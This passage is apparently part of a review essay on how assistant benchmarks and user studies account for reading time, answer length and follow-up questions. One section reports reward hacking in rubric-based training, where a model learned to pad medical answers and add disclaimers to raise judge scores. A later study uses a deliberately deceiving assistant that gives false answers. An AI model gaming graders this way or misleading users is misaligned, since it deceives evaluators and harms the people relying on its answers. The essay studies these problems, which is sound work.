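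Headings let people jump to the section they want, and XUX doesn't model this. Someone who reads the heading of the boiling section first and skips to the next section never reads the boiling instructions. Sakai and colleagues offer a simpler version in which readers stop only after the overview or at the end of a section. It gives the two orderings 0.93 and 0.82, but it still assumes everyone reads from top to bottom. The U-measure's trailtext would handle jumps better, if someone recorded which parts people read.

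### A separate score for comprehensiveness

Because XUX doesn't account for missing information, Sakai and colleagues add a second score. They collect at least two summaries for the same query and pool all the sections. Labelers judge how well each summary covers each section in the pool, and a summary always covers its own sections perfectly.

In their example, one summary contributes two sections and another contributes one. The first covers its own two sections perfectly and the third partially. If "perfectly" is worth 1 and "partially" 0.5, its coverage is divided between the three sections in the proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The comprehensiveness score compares these proportions with an even split:

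> Comp = 1 − JSD(proportions, even split)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The first summary scores 0.983. The second has proportions of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and scores 0.792.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

> SGSS = XUX + w × Comp

Here w determines how much comprehensiveness counts, and its value can change which egg summary scores higher. Suppose a short summary has only the overview and the section on leaving eggs out, while a longer one adds the section on boiling at the end. The short one has an XUX of 1.00 and the longer one 0.96. But the boiling section is now in the pool and the short summary doesn't cover it, so the short summary's comprehensiveness is 0.81, compared with 1.00 for the longer one. The longer summary scores higher if w is more than about 0.21, even though it adds only instructions the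 user didn't ask for. Checking whether each pooled section is relevant to the query would prevent this.

Sakai and colleagues plan to fit the weights to people's choices between pairs of summaries, then test whether the score predicts choices on other pairs. The same people will label every heading and statement, so they will have read both summaries in full. Their choices are therefore unlikely to reflect the impatience that XUX is meant to model.

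They also plan to create worse versions of some summaries by removing all the headings or the first section. They will assume that people prefer the original, as long as any section they remove contained at least one relevant statement. This is reasonable if the first section answers the question. But if a long section has only one relevant sentence, the assumption would train the score to rate the longer text higher without checking whether readers prefer it.

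The paper contains plans and worked examples but does not test the measure. Sakai and colleagues were still collecting data in May 2026 and promised to report the outcome elsewhere. They do not appear to have published any results by early December.

### The cost of a follow-up question

All these scores treat the answer as the end of the exchange, but a user who needs more can ask again. Suppose an assistant gives only the first 20 words of Answer A, which take five seconds to read, ten seconds less than the full answer. A user who needs the two-hour exception then spends ten seconds typing a question, one second waiting and 7.5 seconds reading 30 more words. The follow-up takes 18.5 seconds, so the short answer saves time on average if fewer than 54% of users ask.

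Slower typing lowers that threshold. If a message takes 30 to 45 seconds to write, as in the political chats, the short answer saves time only if fewer than about one user in four or five asks for more. But even with two follow-ups of 18.5 seconds each, the short answer would take 42 seconds, compared with 100 for Answer B.

This calculation counts only the people who ask. Someone who has never heard of the two-hour limit won't ask about it, so they miss a gain of 0.6 without spending any time. A score for the whole conversation needs to include the gains users miss because they never learned something.

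Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, modeled when people end a conversation. They had 51 people in China ask questions they really wanted answered, while 25 others played the assistant and looked up the answers. Their model multiplies two probabilities after each turn:

> chance of continuing = patience × (1 − satisfaction)

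Patience is the probability that the user is still willing to go on, and satisfaction is the probability that they already have enough information. As in the foraging model, a user may leave because they have run out of patience or because they are satisfied.

Chu and colleagues tested whether the model could tell which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. With other people's ratings of each turn, the model was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for taking the median rating. With the user's own ratings, both methods reached about 87%. Using the user's own ratings therefore improved accuracy far more than modeling when the user would leave.

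Satisfied users also had longer conversations, averaging 3.15 assistant replies compared with 2.62 for dissatisfied users. The extra replies may have come from people who found the assistant helpful and asked for more. A fixed penalty for every turn would lower the scores of these conversations.

Chu and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated much lower than outside judges had. In eight, the user complained that replies were too short to be useful, and in three, that they were too long. Since people wrote these replies, the proportions could easily be reversed for a language model.

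### Training on the whole conversation

Developers usually train assistants on the quality of the next reply, which does little to reward asking a question first. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead trained a model on the expected quality of the whole conversation. To score each possible reply, they had a second language model play the user and continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They did this three times per reply and averaged the scores. A clarifying question could then score well if it led to a better answer.

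The score for a conversation has three parts:

> reward = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score measures the final result, such as how closely a document matches a target text. The middle term is a penalty of λ for each token that users read or write. A model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

For writing tasks, λ was 0.0001, so a minute of reading (about 320 tokens) carried a penalty of 0.03. For coding and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so the same minute carried a penalty of 0.16. These penalties don't account for the extra time it usually takes to write a word rather than read one.

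The penalty can't exceed 1, and for mathematics it reaches that limit at 2,000 tokens. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the original model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote an average of 3,400 tokens per mathematics conversation. Adding another thousand tokens to a conversation of that length would not have increased the penalty.

Even so, the best trained version wrote only 2,370 tokens and solved 16.5% of the problems, while the original solved 11.0%. On writing tasks, it wrote 2,000 tokens instead of 2,490 and matched the target documents somewhat better.

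Wu and colleagues then tested the model with 201 online workers, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. People using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original, and 15.6% less than those using the original with instructions to ask questions and be concise. Users of the instructed version complained of redundant questions, so simply telling a model to ask more questions can waste time.

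Sessions averaged 28.4 minutes, including breaks. If the three groups were about the same size, these percentages imply averages of roughly 26 minutes with the trained model, 29 with the original and 31 with the instructed version. Wu and colleagues also report that satisfaction rose by 17.6%. People rated the documents they wrote with the trained model an average of 8.50 on a scale from 1 to 10.

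A saving of three minutes is encouraging, but the study can't show that asking questions early reduces the number of follow-ups, because everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges. The saving must have come from faster exchanges or from fewer exchanges after the eighth. Some of it may have been waiting time, since shorter replies take less time to generate. Because no group used a model trained without the token penalty, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

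### Newer scores that charge for effort

Zeng and colleagues used a much smaller penalty. Their model drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond, and revises the draft if it expects a complaint. The reward for a conversation is:

> reward = task score − 0.01 × effort
>
> effort = 0.5 × turns + 0.4 × tokens read + 0.1 × tokens written

Each part of the effort is a fraction of a maximum, so the penalty can never exceed 0.01. Even so, the model showed users 38% less text in mathematics, 31% less in writing and 13% less in coding than a version trained without the penalty. That version used all six available turns in every writing conversation.

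The reason is probably the training method, which compares several conversations about the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides by the spread within the group. If two conversations both solve the problem, their rewards differ only because of effort, and dividing by the spread magnifies that difference. In a group of two, the model gets as strong a signal to prefer the easier conversation as to prefer a right answer over a wrong one.

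The penalty may have lowered quality slightly. Scores fell from 82.2 to 79.6 in mathematics and from 54.4 to 51.1 in coding, though these differences could be due to chance. All the users were simulated, and Zeng and colleagues say a study with people is the most important next step.

Their measure of effort also leaves out waiting time. The model can write up to four drafts before showing one, and the hidden drafts add nothing to the measured effort because nobody reads them, even though a real user would have to wait for them.

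Imai and colleagues scored existing conversations instead of training a model. Their productivity score is the quality of the result minus a penalty for the tokens in the conversation, both measured in standard deviations from the average for that task. How much each token lowers the score therefore depends on how much the conversations in the sample vary, not on the value of the user's time.

Imai and colleagues compared the quality of results with the length of the conversation in four tasks. For summaries of related research, longer conversations tended to have better results (rank correlation 0.55). For charts based on a data set, longer conversations tended to have worse results (−0.48). A single penalty for length would penalize the research summaries too heavily, and Imai and colleagues recommend comparing productivity only within a task.

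They also found that assistants asked probing questions in 44% of their turns in the most productive quarter of sessions and 27% in the least productive quarter. But the average number of such turns was 1.81 in both groups. The percentage was higher in the productive sessions because they were shorter, and shorter sessions score higher by definition.

Other recent benchmarks record effort in ways that only partly reflect the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests how well models clarify requests and penalizes interaction, but the penalty mainly reflects the tokens the assistant uses. *MT-PingEval* (2026) gives two models a fixed number of tokens and varies how many turns they can split them into. This avoids setting a penalty per token, but it treats 16 short messages as no more effort than two long ones.

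*IDRBench* (2026) reports the number of turns and tokens alongside the improvement in a research agent's report. Grok-4.1-Fast gained 7.97 points from an average of 1.08 exchanges with the user, and some agents that asked more often gained less. Questions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 250 tokens, which would take a person about 47 seconds to read before replying.

*SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants, includes a stopping model in which a simulated user abandons the session if their confidence in the assistant falls to zero. The assistant then can't finish the remaining tasks, so the user's patience affects its score. The benchmark also reports a cost per session, but this is only the dollar price of the assistant's tokens and doesn't include the user's time.

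## Corrections for length in current assistant benchmarks

Few benchmarks for assistants estimate the user's time, but several correct their scores for the length of the answer. Length is easy to count and, for texts of the same kind, roughly determines reading time. The designers of these corrections, however, were mostly trying to offset judges' tendency to give longer answers higher scores.

### Longer answers from rubric training

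Length corrections are meant for cases like the training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The run trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions, each with its own rubric. A model judge scored every answer against its rubric, and the training made high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

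Three stronger models then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. With the rubrics in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
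| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, probably because most rubric criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a particular fact or at least three symptoms of a disease. Of the 12,956 criteria the study sorted, those of this kind carried 90.2% of the total weight, while those that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A model that can't see the rubric therefore benefits from mentioning everything that might be on it.

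The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. The original model met 25.6% of the criteria for them, and the trained model met 60.4%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without having more medical knowledge.

Across training, the study found that answers to the same question tended to be longer when they met more of the criteria for content (a correlation of 0.53). Meeting criteria about what to avoid had almost no relationship with length. The study describes this evidence as correlational because it did not train a second model on rubrics with a different balance of the two.

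An experiment with KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026, comes closer to testing the cause. Its developers trained one version with a judge that marked each criterion separately and added up the points, and another with a judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score. The first version's answers grew to about twice the length of the second's. A possible reason is that one more fact always earns points under separate marking, while an overall score stops rising once the answer seems good enough.

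### How OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well assistants handle health questions, has 5,000 conversations and criteria written by doctors. Some criteria subtract points for errors, but by the same study's count, 76.1% of the weight rewards content. On HealthBench, the study's trained model gave answers 1.7 times as long as the original model's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports length-adjusted HealthBench scores. It explains that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria even when the extra length makes them less useful, and that a developer could use length to raise a score without improving the model.

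To find the size of the adjustment, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes. It then estimated how much the score rose with length, assuming a straight line. Suppose a model scores 50 with answers of 1,500 characters and 56 with answers of 2,500. It has gained 6 points from 1,000 characters, or 3 points per 500, so the adjustment would charge 3 points for every 500 characters:

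> adjusted score = raw score − charge × (characters − 2,000) / 500

On HealthBench, an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. OpenAI uses a different length adjustment for each version of the test. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, HealthBench Professional consists of requests from clinicians, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that doctors agreed were especially important.

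| Version | Charge per 500 characters | Charge per minute of reading |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 points | 0.6 points |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 points | 4.2 points |
| HealthBench | 2.99 points | 8.5 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 points | 11.2 points |

The last column is a conversion, not part of OpenAI's method. At the average reading speed, 500 characters of English take about 21 seconds.

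The neutral point of 2,000 characters, or 84 seconds of reading, does not affect comparisons between models, because moving it to 3,000 would raise every model's HealthBench score by the same 5.98 points. Only the penalty per character determines how much a difference in length counts.

### Models that change places

The adjustment is large enough to matter for models that write answers of similar length. These are the HealthBench results for four of OpenAI's faster models:

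| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 characters | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 characters | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 characters | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 characters | 50.9 | 51.4 |

Correcting for length reduces GPT-5.2 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.6 points to 1.0. GPT-5.2 Instant's answers were 421 characters longer on average, which is about 18 seconds of reading. The correction also moves GPT-5.5 Instant from second place to first.

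The effect is greater when lengths differ more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same length adjustment to eight larger models. GPT-5.1 had the highest raw HealthBench score of the eight, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. After the adjustment, it had the lowest, 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, and its score rose from 55.6, the second lowest, to 57.0, tied for second highest.

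This reversal depends on the size of the length penalty. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol would tie at a penalty of 1.75 points per 500 characters. The HealthBench penalty of 2.99 is well above that and puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, but the HealthBench Professional penalty of 1.47 would leave GPT-5.1 ahead. OpenAI gives no margin of error for the penalties in either system card, so it is hard to tell how reliable the closer rankings are.

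Small differences on HealthBench may not mean much. OpenAI considers the original test to be nearing the point where it can't distinguish the strongest models, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. On that version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 and gave shorter answers, so no length penalty could reverse their order.

As a rough check, the adjustment can also be applied to the model trained on medical rubrics. Its raw HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's adjustment would subtract 8.2 points for the extra length, leaving a gain of 1.4. This is closer to the result from judges working without rubrics, who rated the trained model's HealthBench answers slightly worse overall than the original's.

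KMed-31B's developers reported their scores both ways. The table shows the results for models answering without a separate reasoning stage:

| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

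When scores are corrected for length, KMed-31B falls from first to third on HealthBench Hard, and its improvement over its base model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. The scores imply that KMed-31B's answers on this test averaged about 4,100 characters, which would take a person almost three minutes to read, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 1,700, which would take a little over one minute.

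On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 loses first place to GPT-5.6 Sol once the length penalty is applied. This result is less secure because the two would tie if the penalty were about a fifth lower. The developers also used GPT-5-mini as the grader, which the original HealthBench reports did not. A penalty that corrects for how length affects one grader's scores may be too high or too low for another's.

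Adjusting for length reversed the ranking of two ways of using a rubric in KMed-31B's training. Among versions trained to reason before answering, the one trained by marking each criterion separately had a raw score of 56.19 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 50.50 for the one trained with an overall score. After the adjustment, the scores were 3.82 and 31.94. Answers from the first version must have averaged about 8,700 characters, or six minutes of reading. The developers chose the overall score for the final model.

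### Why the charge is not a price for time

HealthBench's length adjustment subtracts 2.99 points per 500 characters, which amounts to 0.14 points per second of reading. OpenAI set the size of the adjustment by measuring how much extra credit the grading system gives a model for writing more, not by estimating how much a reader values a second.

The length adjustment helps prevent developers from raising their scores just by making answers longer. If a developer simply makes an assistant more verbose, its raw score should rise, and the adjustment should subtract roughly the same amount. The adjusted score improves only if the extra text adds more points than extra text usually does.

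The length penalty also removes credit for useful content. When a model writes more, its score rises partly because it includes more facts that help the reader, and may also rise because the grader counts padding as meeting a criterion. Changing the verbosity setting changes both, so the slope combines their effects. A reader who needs the extra facts might willingly spend another 21 seconds reading them.

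The length penalty differs between versions of HealthBench in ways that don't reflect the value of the reader's time. HealthBench Hard is part of HealthBench, so the same answer to the same question can lose 2.99 points per 500 characters in one table and 3.92 in the next, though it takes equally long to read. The intended readers in HealthBench Professional are clinicians, whose time is presumably expensive, yet the penalty for a minute of reading is half that in the original HealthBench.

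HealthBench Consensus is the extreme case, with a length penalty close to zero, because models already score around 95 on it and writing more hardly helps. GPT-5.1's answers to this version averaged 4,171 characters, or almost three minutes of reading, and the adjustment lowered its score by less than one point. If a grading system gave no extra credit for length, this method would set the penalty to zero, even for an answer that took ten minutes to read.

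The length adjustments are also too small to reverse the order of the two egg answers. Counted at six characters per word, Answer A has 360 characters and Answer B has 2,400. Their rubric scores were 80 and 100. With the HealthBench adjustment, Answer B still wins by 97.6 to 89.8. An adjustment of about 4.9 points per 500 characters would make them equal, which is higher than any that OpenAI uses. Other readers might value 85 seconds of their time much more or much less, and the slope gives no basis for choosing between those values.

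A benchmark could keep the formula but base the length penalty on how much people value their reading time. Researchers would ask people to choose between a more complete answer and a shorter one, then estimate how many rubric points make up for a minute of reading. They would need separate estimates for different kinds of users and questions.

### Corrections to win rates

Earlier corrections dealt with side-by-side comparisons. In AlpacaEval, a model judge compares each answer with a reference answer to the same question, and the tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. When GPT-4 was a common judge, researchers found that it tended to favor longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality, so a model could raise its win rate by writing more.

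In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from several factors. In simplified form:

> log-odds of winning = difference in quality + b × difference in length

The number b measures how strongly the judge responds to length. Once b is estimated, removing the length term gives the model's expected win rate if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the length term accounts for 0.30 of that. Removing it leaves 0.11, which is a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

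*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the length correction made AlpacaEval's score harder to raise through verbosity and brought its ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote. This is reasonable evidence that the corrected judge behaved more like human voters. It doesn't show that the score reflected reading time, because the voters may not have read the responses in full.

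A later variant, AdapAlpaca, avoids estimating b by comparing each answer with a reference answer of about the same length. The AdapAlpaca paper argues that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for that information, as with HealthBench.

Arena applies a correction like AlpacaEval's to human votes. Its style control, introduced in 2024, adds differences in length and formatting, such as headings and lists, to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings. The resulting ratings estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Arena can still adjust its ratings this way, while AlpacaEval's correction is now mainly of historical interest.

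This kind of correction has a drawback for a time-aware score, because it removes the effect of length whether voters favor long answers or dislike them. If voters preferred long answers because they looked impressive, the correction would lower the ratings of long-winded models, as intended. But if voters got tired of reading and began to vote against long answers, the length coefficient b would become negative, and the correction would raise those models' ratings, removing the only sign of impatience in the data.

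HealthBench's method has a similar weakness. If the grading system began to penalize wordiness, more verbose answers would get lower raw scores, and re-estimating the length penalty would turn it into a bonus for length.

OpenAI varied length deliberately by running the same models at several settings, while the regression for AlpacaEval uses whatever differences in length occur between the answers. In the regression, the effects of quality and length are therefore harder to separate when a model is both better and wordier.

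### Counting the characters nobody needed

A charge per character treats 2,000 characters the same way whether the question needed 2,000 or 20. Borisov and colleagues built YapBench to measure unnecessary length more directly. For each of 304 prompts, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. They then counted how many characters a model's answer had beyond that:

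> excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the minimal answer)

The prompts fall into three types. In 60, the user's message is unclear, such as a row of dots, and a short request for clarification is enough. Another 126 are factual questions with a very short answer, and 118 ask for a single line of code or command. The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", at 13 characters. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess over the minimal answer for the three types, and lower is better.

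Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and found that average excess length varied by an order of magnitude. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy, with an average excess of 22.7 characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 86.8. Newer models tended to have slightly more excess, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

Some of the rankings are uncertain. GLM-4.7, in fourth place, scored 66.3 with a margin of error of about ±41, so it could plausibly belong several places higher or lower.

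The averages also conceal where each model is wordy:

| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing to a line of code but about 150 characters to a simple fact, while GPT-4.1 mini did nearly the reverse. A single length penalty based on a model's average would not show this pattern, which is useful to a developer trying to reduce the extra text.

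The differences in reading time are small. GPT-5.2's average excess of 86.8 characters takes less than four seconds to read, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's takes about one. On questions this simple, typing the question or waiting for the reply may take longer than reading the unnecessary part. The median also leaves out a model's occasional long digressions, which probably waste more of people's time. Borisov and colleagues recommend reporting those separately.

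YapBench does not check whether answers are correct. Borisov and colleagues chose questions that almost any assistant can answer, so this omission may matter little when comparing ordinary models. But a wrong short answer can get the same score as a good one.

The method's bigger limitation is that people must agree on a minimal answer. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about it. For the egg question, one reviewer might accept "One week" and another might insist on including the two-hour exception. If the minimal answer is "One week", the most important safety advice in Answer A counts as unnecessary text. Such disagreements would be common in HealthBench, where the right amount of detail depends on the patient and on what the reader already knows.

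YapBench resembles Sakai and Kato's T-measure, but they combined theirs with the S-measure, while YapBench uses length alone.

### Order, difficulty and stopping

All of these corrections give the same result if someone rearranges the sentences of an answer without changing its length or the judge's verdict. Suppose the one-week figure in Answer B moves from word 150 to word 20. The answer still has 400 words and the same three nuggets, so its length adjustment is unchanged. But time-biased gain, with a half-life of 30 seconds, rises from 0.57 to 1.04 because many more readers see the figure before they leave.

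YapBench's measure of excess length does not account for where the answer appears in a response. In its own example, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 were asked for the largest planet in the solar system. Both named Jupiter in their first sentence, then added facts about its size. A reader who wanted only the name had it after about two seconds and could ignore the rest. If the same facts had come first and the name last, the excess length would have been the same, but the reader would have had to search for the name.

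A per-character penalty also assumes, in effect, that everyone reads to the end. If most people stop after a minute, a fourth minute of text takes very little of their time and does them very little good. HealthBench gives full credit for any criterion met in that fourth minute and deducts the full penalty for its characters. A discount based on a model of when readers stop would reduce the credit, and an estimate of expected reading time would reduce the penalty.

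Counting characters is a slightly better guide to difficulty than counting words when a text uses long words, but it is still imperfect. Cekini and colleagues studied model rewrites of news articles that had roughly 2% more characters than the originals, including spaces, but a slightly shorter predicted reading time. A per-character penalty would therefore have penalized the rewrites more. The difference is too small to matter much here, but a dense explanation of drug interactions could take much longer to read than a friendly paragraph about drinking water of the same length.

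A linear length adjustment also doesn't account for how a model distributes its length between questions. One assistant might write 2,000 characters every time, while another writes 500 for simple questions and 3,500 for complicated ones. If half the questions are of each kind, both average 2,000 characters and the adjustment changes neither score. The second assistant could save readers over a minute on each simple question and give them more detail where they need it, but it would score higher than the first only if its longer answers met enough extra criteria to outweigh any that its shorter ones missed.

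## What user studies show about time, satisfaction and checking

Time-aware scores and length corrections assume that an answer is better if people get the same content from it in less time. But people in a user study who finish sooner may have understood the answer faster, or they may have stopped looking for mistakes. Researchers can tell which only if they also record something besides time, such as whether people completed the task correctly or noticed a mistake planted in the answer.

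### Choosing a night out by chat

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, timed whole searches, including typing and waiting. In an online experiment in March and April 2026, 362 adults from New York and New Jersey searched a catalog of about 4,000 real events in New York City and chose the one they most wanted to attend. Allu and Kagan randomly gave each person menus with a search box, a chat assistant, or both. The assistant could recommend only events from the same catalog.

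Participants also chose between a ticket to their event and various sums of money up to $50. One in 20 received what they chose in one of these decisions, so people had a reason to search properly and to be honest about what the event was worth to them.

| | Menus | Chat | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 156 | 102 |
| Average search time | 2.75 min | 3.57 min | 2.91 min |
| Chose one of the first ten events shown | 49.0% | 62.8% | 52.9% |
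| Average value of the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Satisfaction with the event, from 1 to 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

Chat users took 49 seconds longer to search than menu users on average, but spent less time looking at events. Writing messages and waiting for replies took up 36.8% of their search time, compared with 2.6% for menu users. Subtracting that time leaves roughly 135 seconds of looking at events for chat users and 161 for menu users. The real gap may be larger, because Allu and Kagan estimated writing time from the number of characters typed, so any pause to think of a request counted as looking at events.

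The extra time did not lead to better choices. Chat users were less satisfied with their event than either of the other groups, and valued it less than people who had both tools did. The $2.96 difference in value between the chat and menu groups could be due to chance.

The chat interface mainly harmed people who had no particular event in mind, about a third of the sample. In this group, chat users valued their choice almost $16 less than menu users did. Among people looking for a specific event, the interface made no significant difference. Allu and Kagan asked people whether they had a specific event in mind only after the search, so a disappointing search may have influenced some replies.

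Without a menu, chat users have to guess what is available. On average, they searched 1.10 of the catalog's three broad categories, compared with 1.87 for menu users, and made about twice as many requests for things the catalog didn't contain. One person, for example, asked for food-related events.

Allu and Kagan also suggest that writing and waiting tired people out, so they settled for an event near the top of the list. Because people were randomly assigned, the study shows that chat increased both the share of time spent writing and waiting and the number of choices from the first ten events, but not that the first increase caused the second. The chat assistant listed events by how closely they matched the request, while the menus listed them by date, so choosing from the top may have made more sense in chat.

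The participants were first-time users on desktop computers, and people may write better requests with practice. Allu and Kagan also excluded anyone whose session lasted less than a third of the median or more than three times the median, which may have removed people for whom an interface worked unusually quickly or slowly.

An estimate based only on the length of the assistant's replies would miss more than a third of the time chat users spent. Timing the whole session, as Wu and colleagues did in their writing study, avoids this problem.

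### Faster reviews after a clarifying question

Assistants that ask questions before answering can save people from requesting changes later. *Is That Clear?* tested whether such questions also affect how carefully people check the answer. Its 180 online participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with a list of requirements on the screen. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before each answer.

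Each answer was about 200 words long. One of the three met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one requirement. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to install when the user needed it within a week. Participants could accept the answer unchanged or write down what they wanted changed.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
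| Time evaluating it and requesting changes | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |
| Later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% |

People who had been asked questions also spent less time reviewing correct answers, 53.3 seconds compared with 75.5 for the others. At the average reading speed, 200 words take about 50 seconds, so the first group had time to read the answer about once, and the second had about 25 seconds beyond that. An estimate based on word count would give both groups the same time.

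It is less certain that the questions made people catch fewer errors. The rise in the number of faulty answers people accepted was statistically significant. The differences in naming and noticing faults were not, but the study was too small to rule out real differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 38% and 30%, it would have needed about 550 faulty answers per group, each reviewed by a different person. It had 180 per group, from 90 people.

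Comparing faults within the group that answered questions gives better evidence. People in this group named the fault 23% of the time when it was in a part of the answer that the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it was elsewhere. The same people saw both kinds of fault, so general carelessness can't explain the difference. Someone who has said they want to install the lock themselves may see that the answer reflects this, feel that installation is settled, and miss the delivery date.

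Some of the time saved was a real benefit. Participants asked for changes based on personal taste in 11% of answers, down from 19%, because the answers already reflected what they wanted. Their satisfaction with the assistant also rose from 4.9 to 5.3 out of 7. But the review times don't include the time participants spent answering the questions, so they can't show whether people saved time overall.

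Whether the questions do more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose one answer in ten is faulty and people accept answers at the same rates as in the experiment. For every 100 answers, the questions would lead people to accept 13.5 more correct ones and 1.3 more faulty ones. That may be worthwhile for earbuds but not for medicines. The acceptance rates might differ with a more accurate assistant, because two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty, which may have made participants suspicious.

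Participants still accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the fault. They said this after the researchers had explained the fault, so some may have overestimated what they had noticed.

Checking may be worse outside the experiment. Participants were told to compare each answer with the requirements and couldn't move on for the first 20 seconds. The faults were also relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that required looking at a source.

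### What happens when people skip the source

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, tested what people lose when they trust an assistant instead of looking at the source. In the study, 917 people in the United States and Britain answered three rounds of three questions about news and history videos. The videos were either under a minute long or between one and five minutes. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that had processed the videos in advance and could reply instantly.

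For one group, the assistant was helpful throughout. For another, it was helpful in the first two rounds and gave plausible but false answers in the third. The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. These are the shares of correct answers for the longer videos, calculated from the published differences:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
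|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving assistant | 81% | 17% |

People who had the helpful assistant and skipped the relevant part of the video did almost as well as people who watched it without an assistant, and they finished faster. In the third round, people with longer videos and the helpful assistant took 37% less time than people with no assistant. If the assistant is right, the time people save by skipping the source is mostly a real gain.

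With longer videos, people using the deceiving assistant still finished the third round 24% faster than people with no assistant, but they answered about 60% of the questions without watching the relevant part. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies they got only a little over 40% of their answers right. With short videos, the time saving disappeared, perhaps because some people became suspicious and checked.

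People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 with the helpful assistant, the deceiving assistant and no assistant, so it was little help in telling when they were being deceived. With longer videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 9.9% of questions when the assistant was helpful and 13.8% when it was deceiving. A few people seem to have sensed a problem, but most did not.

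The participants had some reason to trust the assistant, since it had been right for two rounds. They were also paid online workers who may have wanted to finish quickly. They chose whether to watch, so careful people may be overrepresented among those who did, and the table probably overstates the effect of watching.

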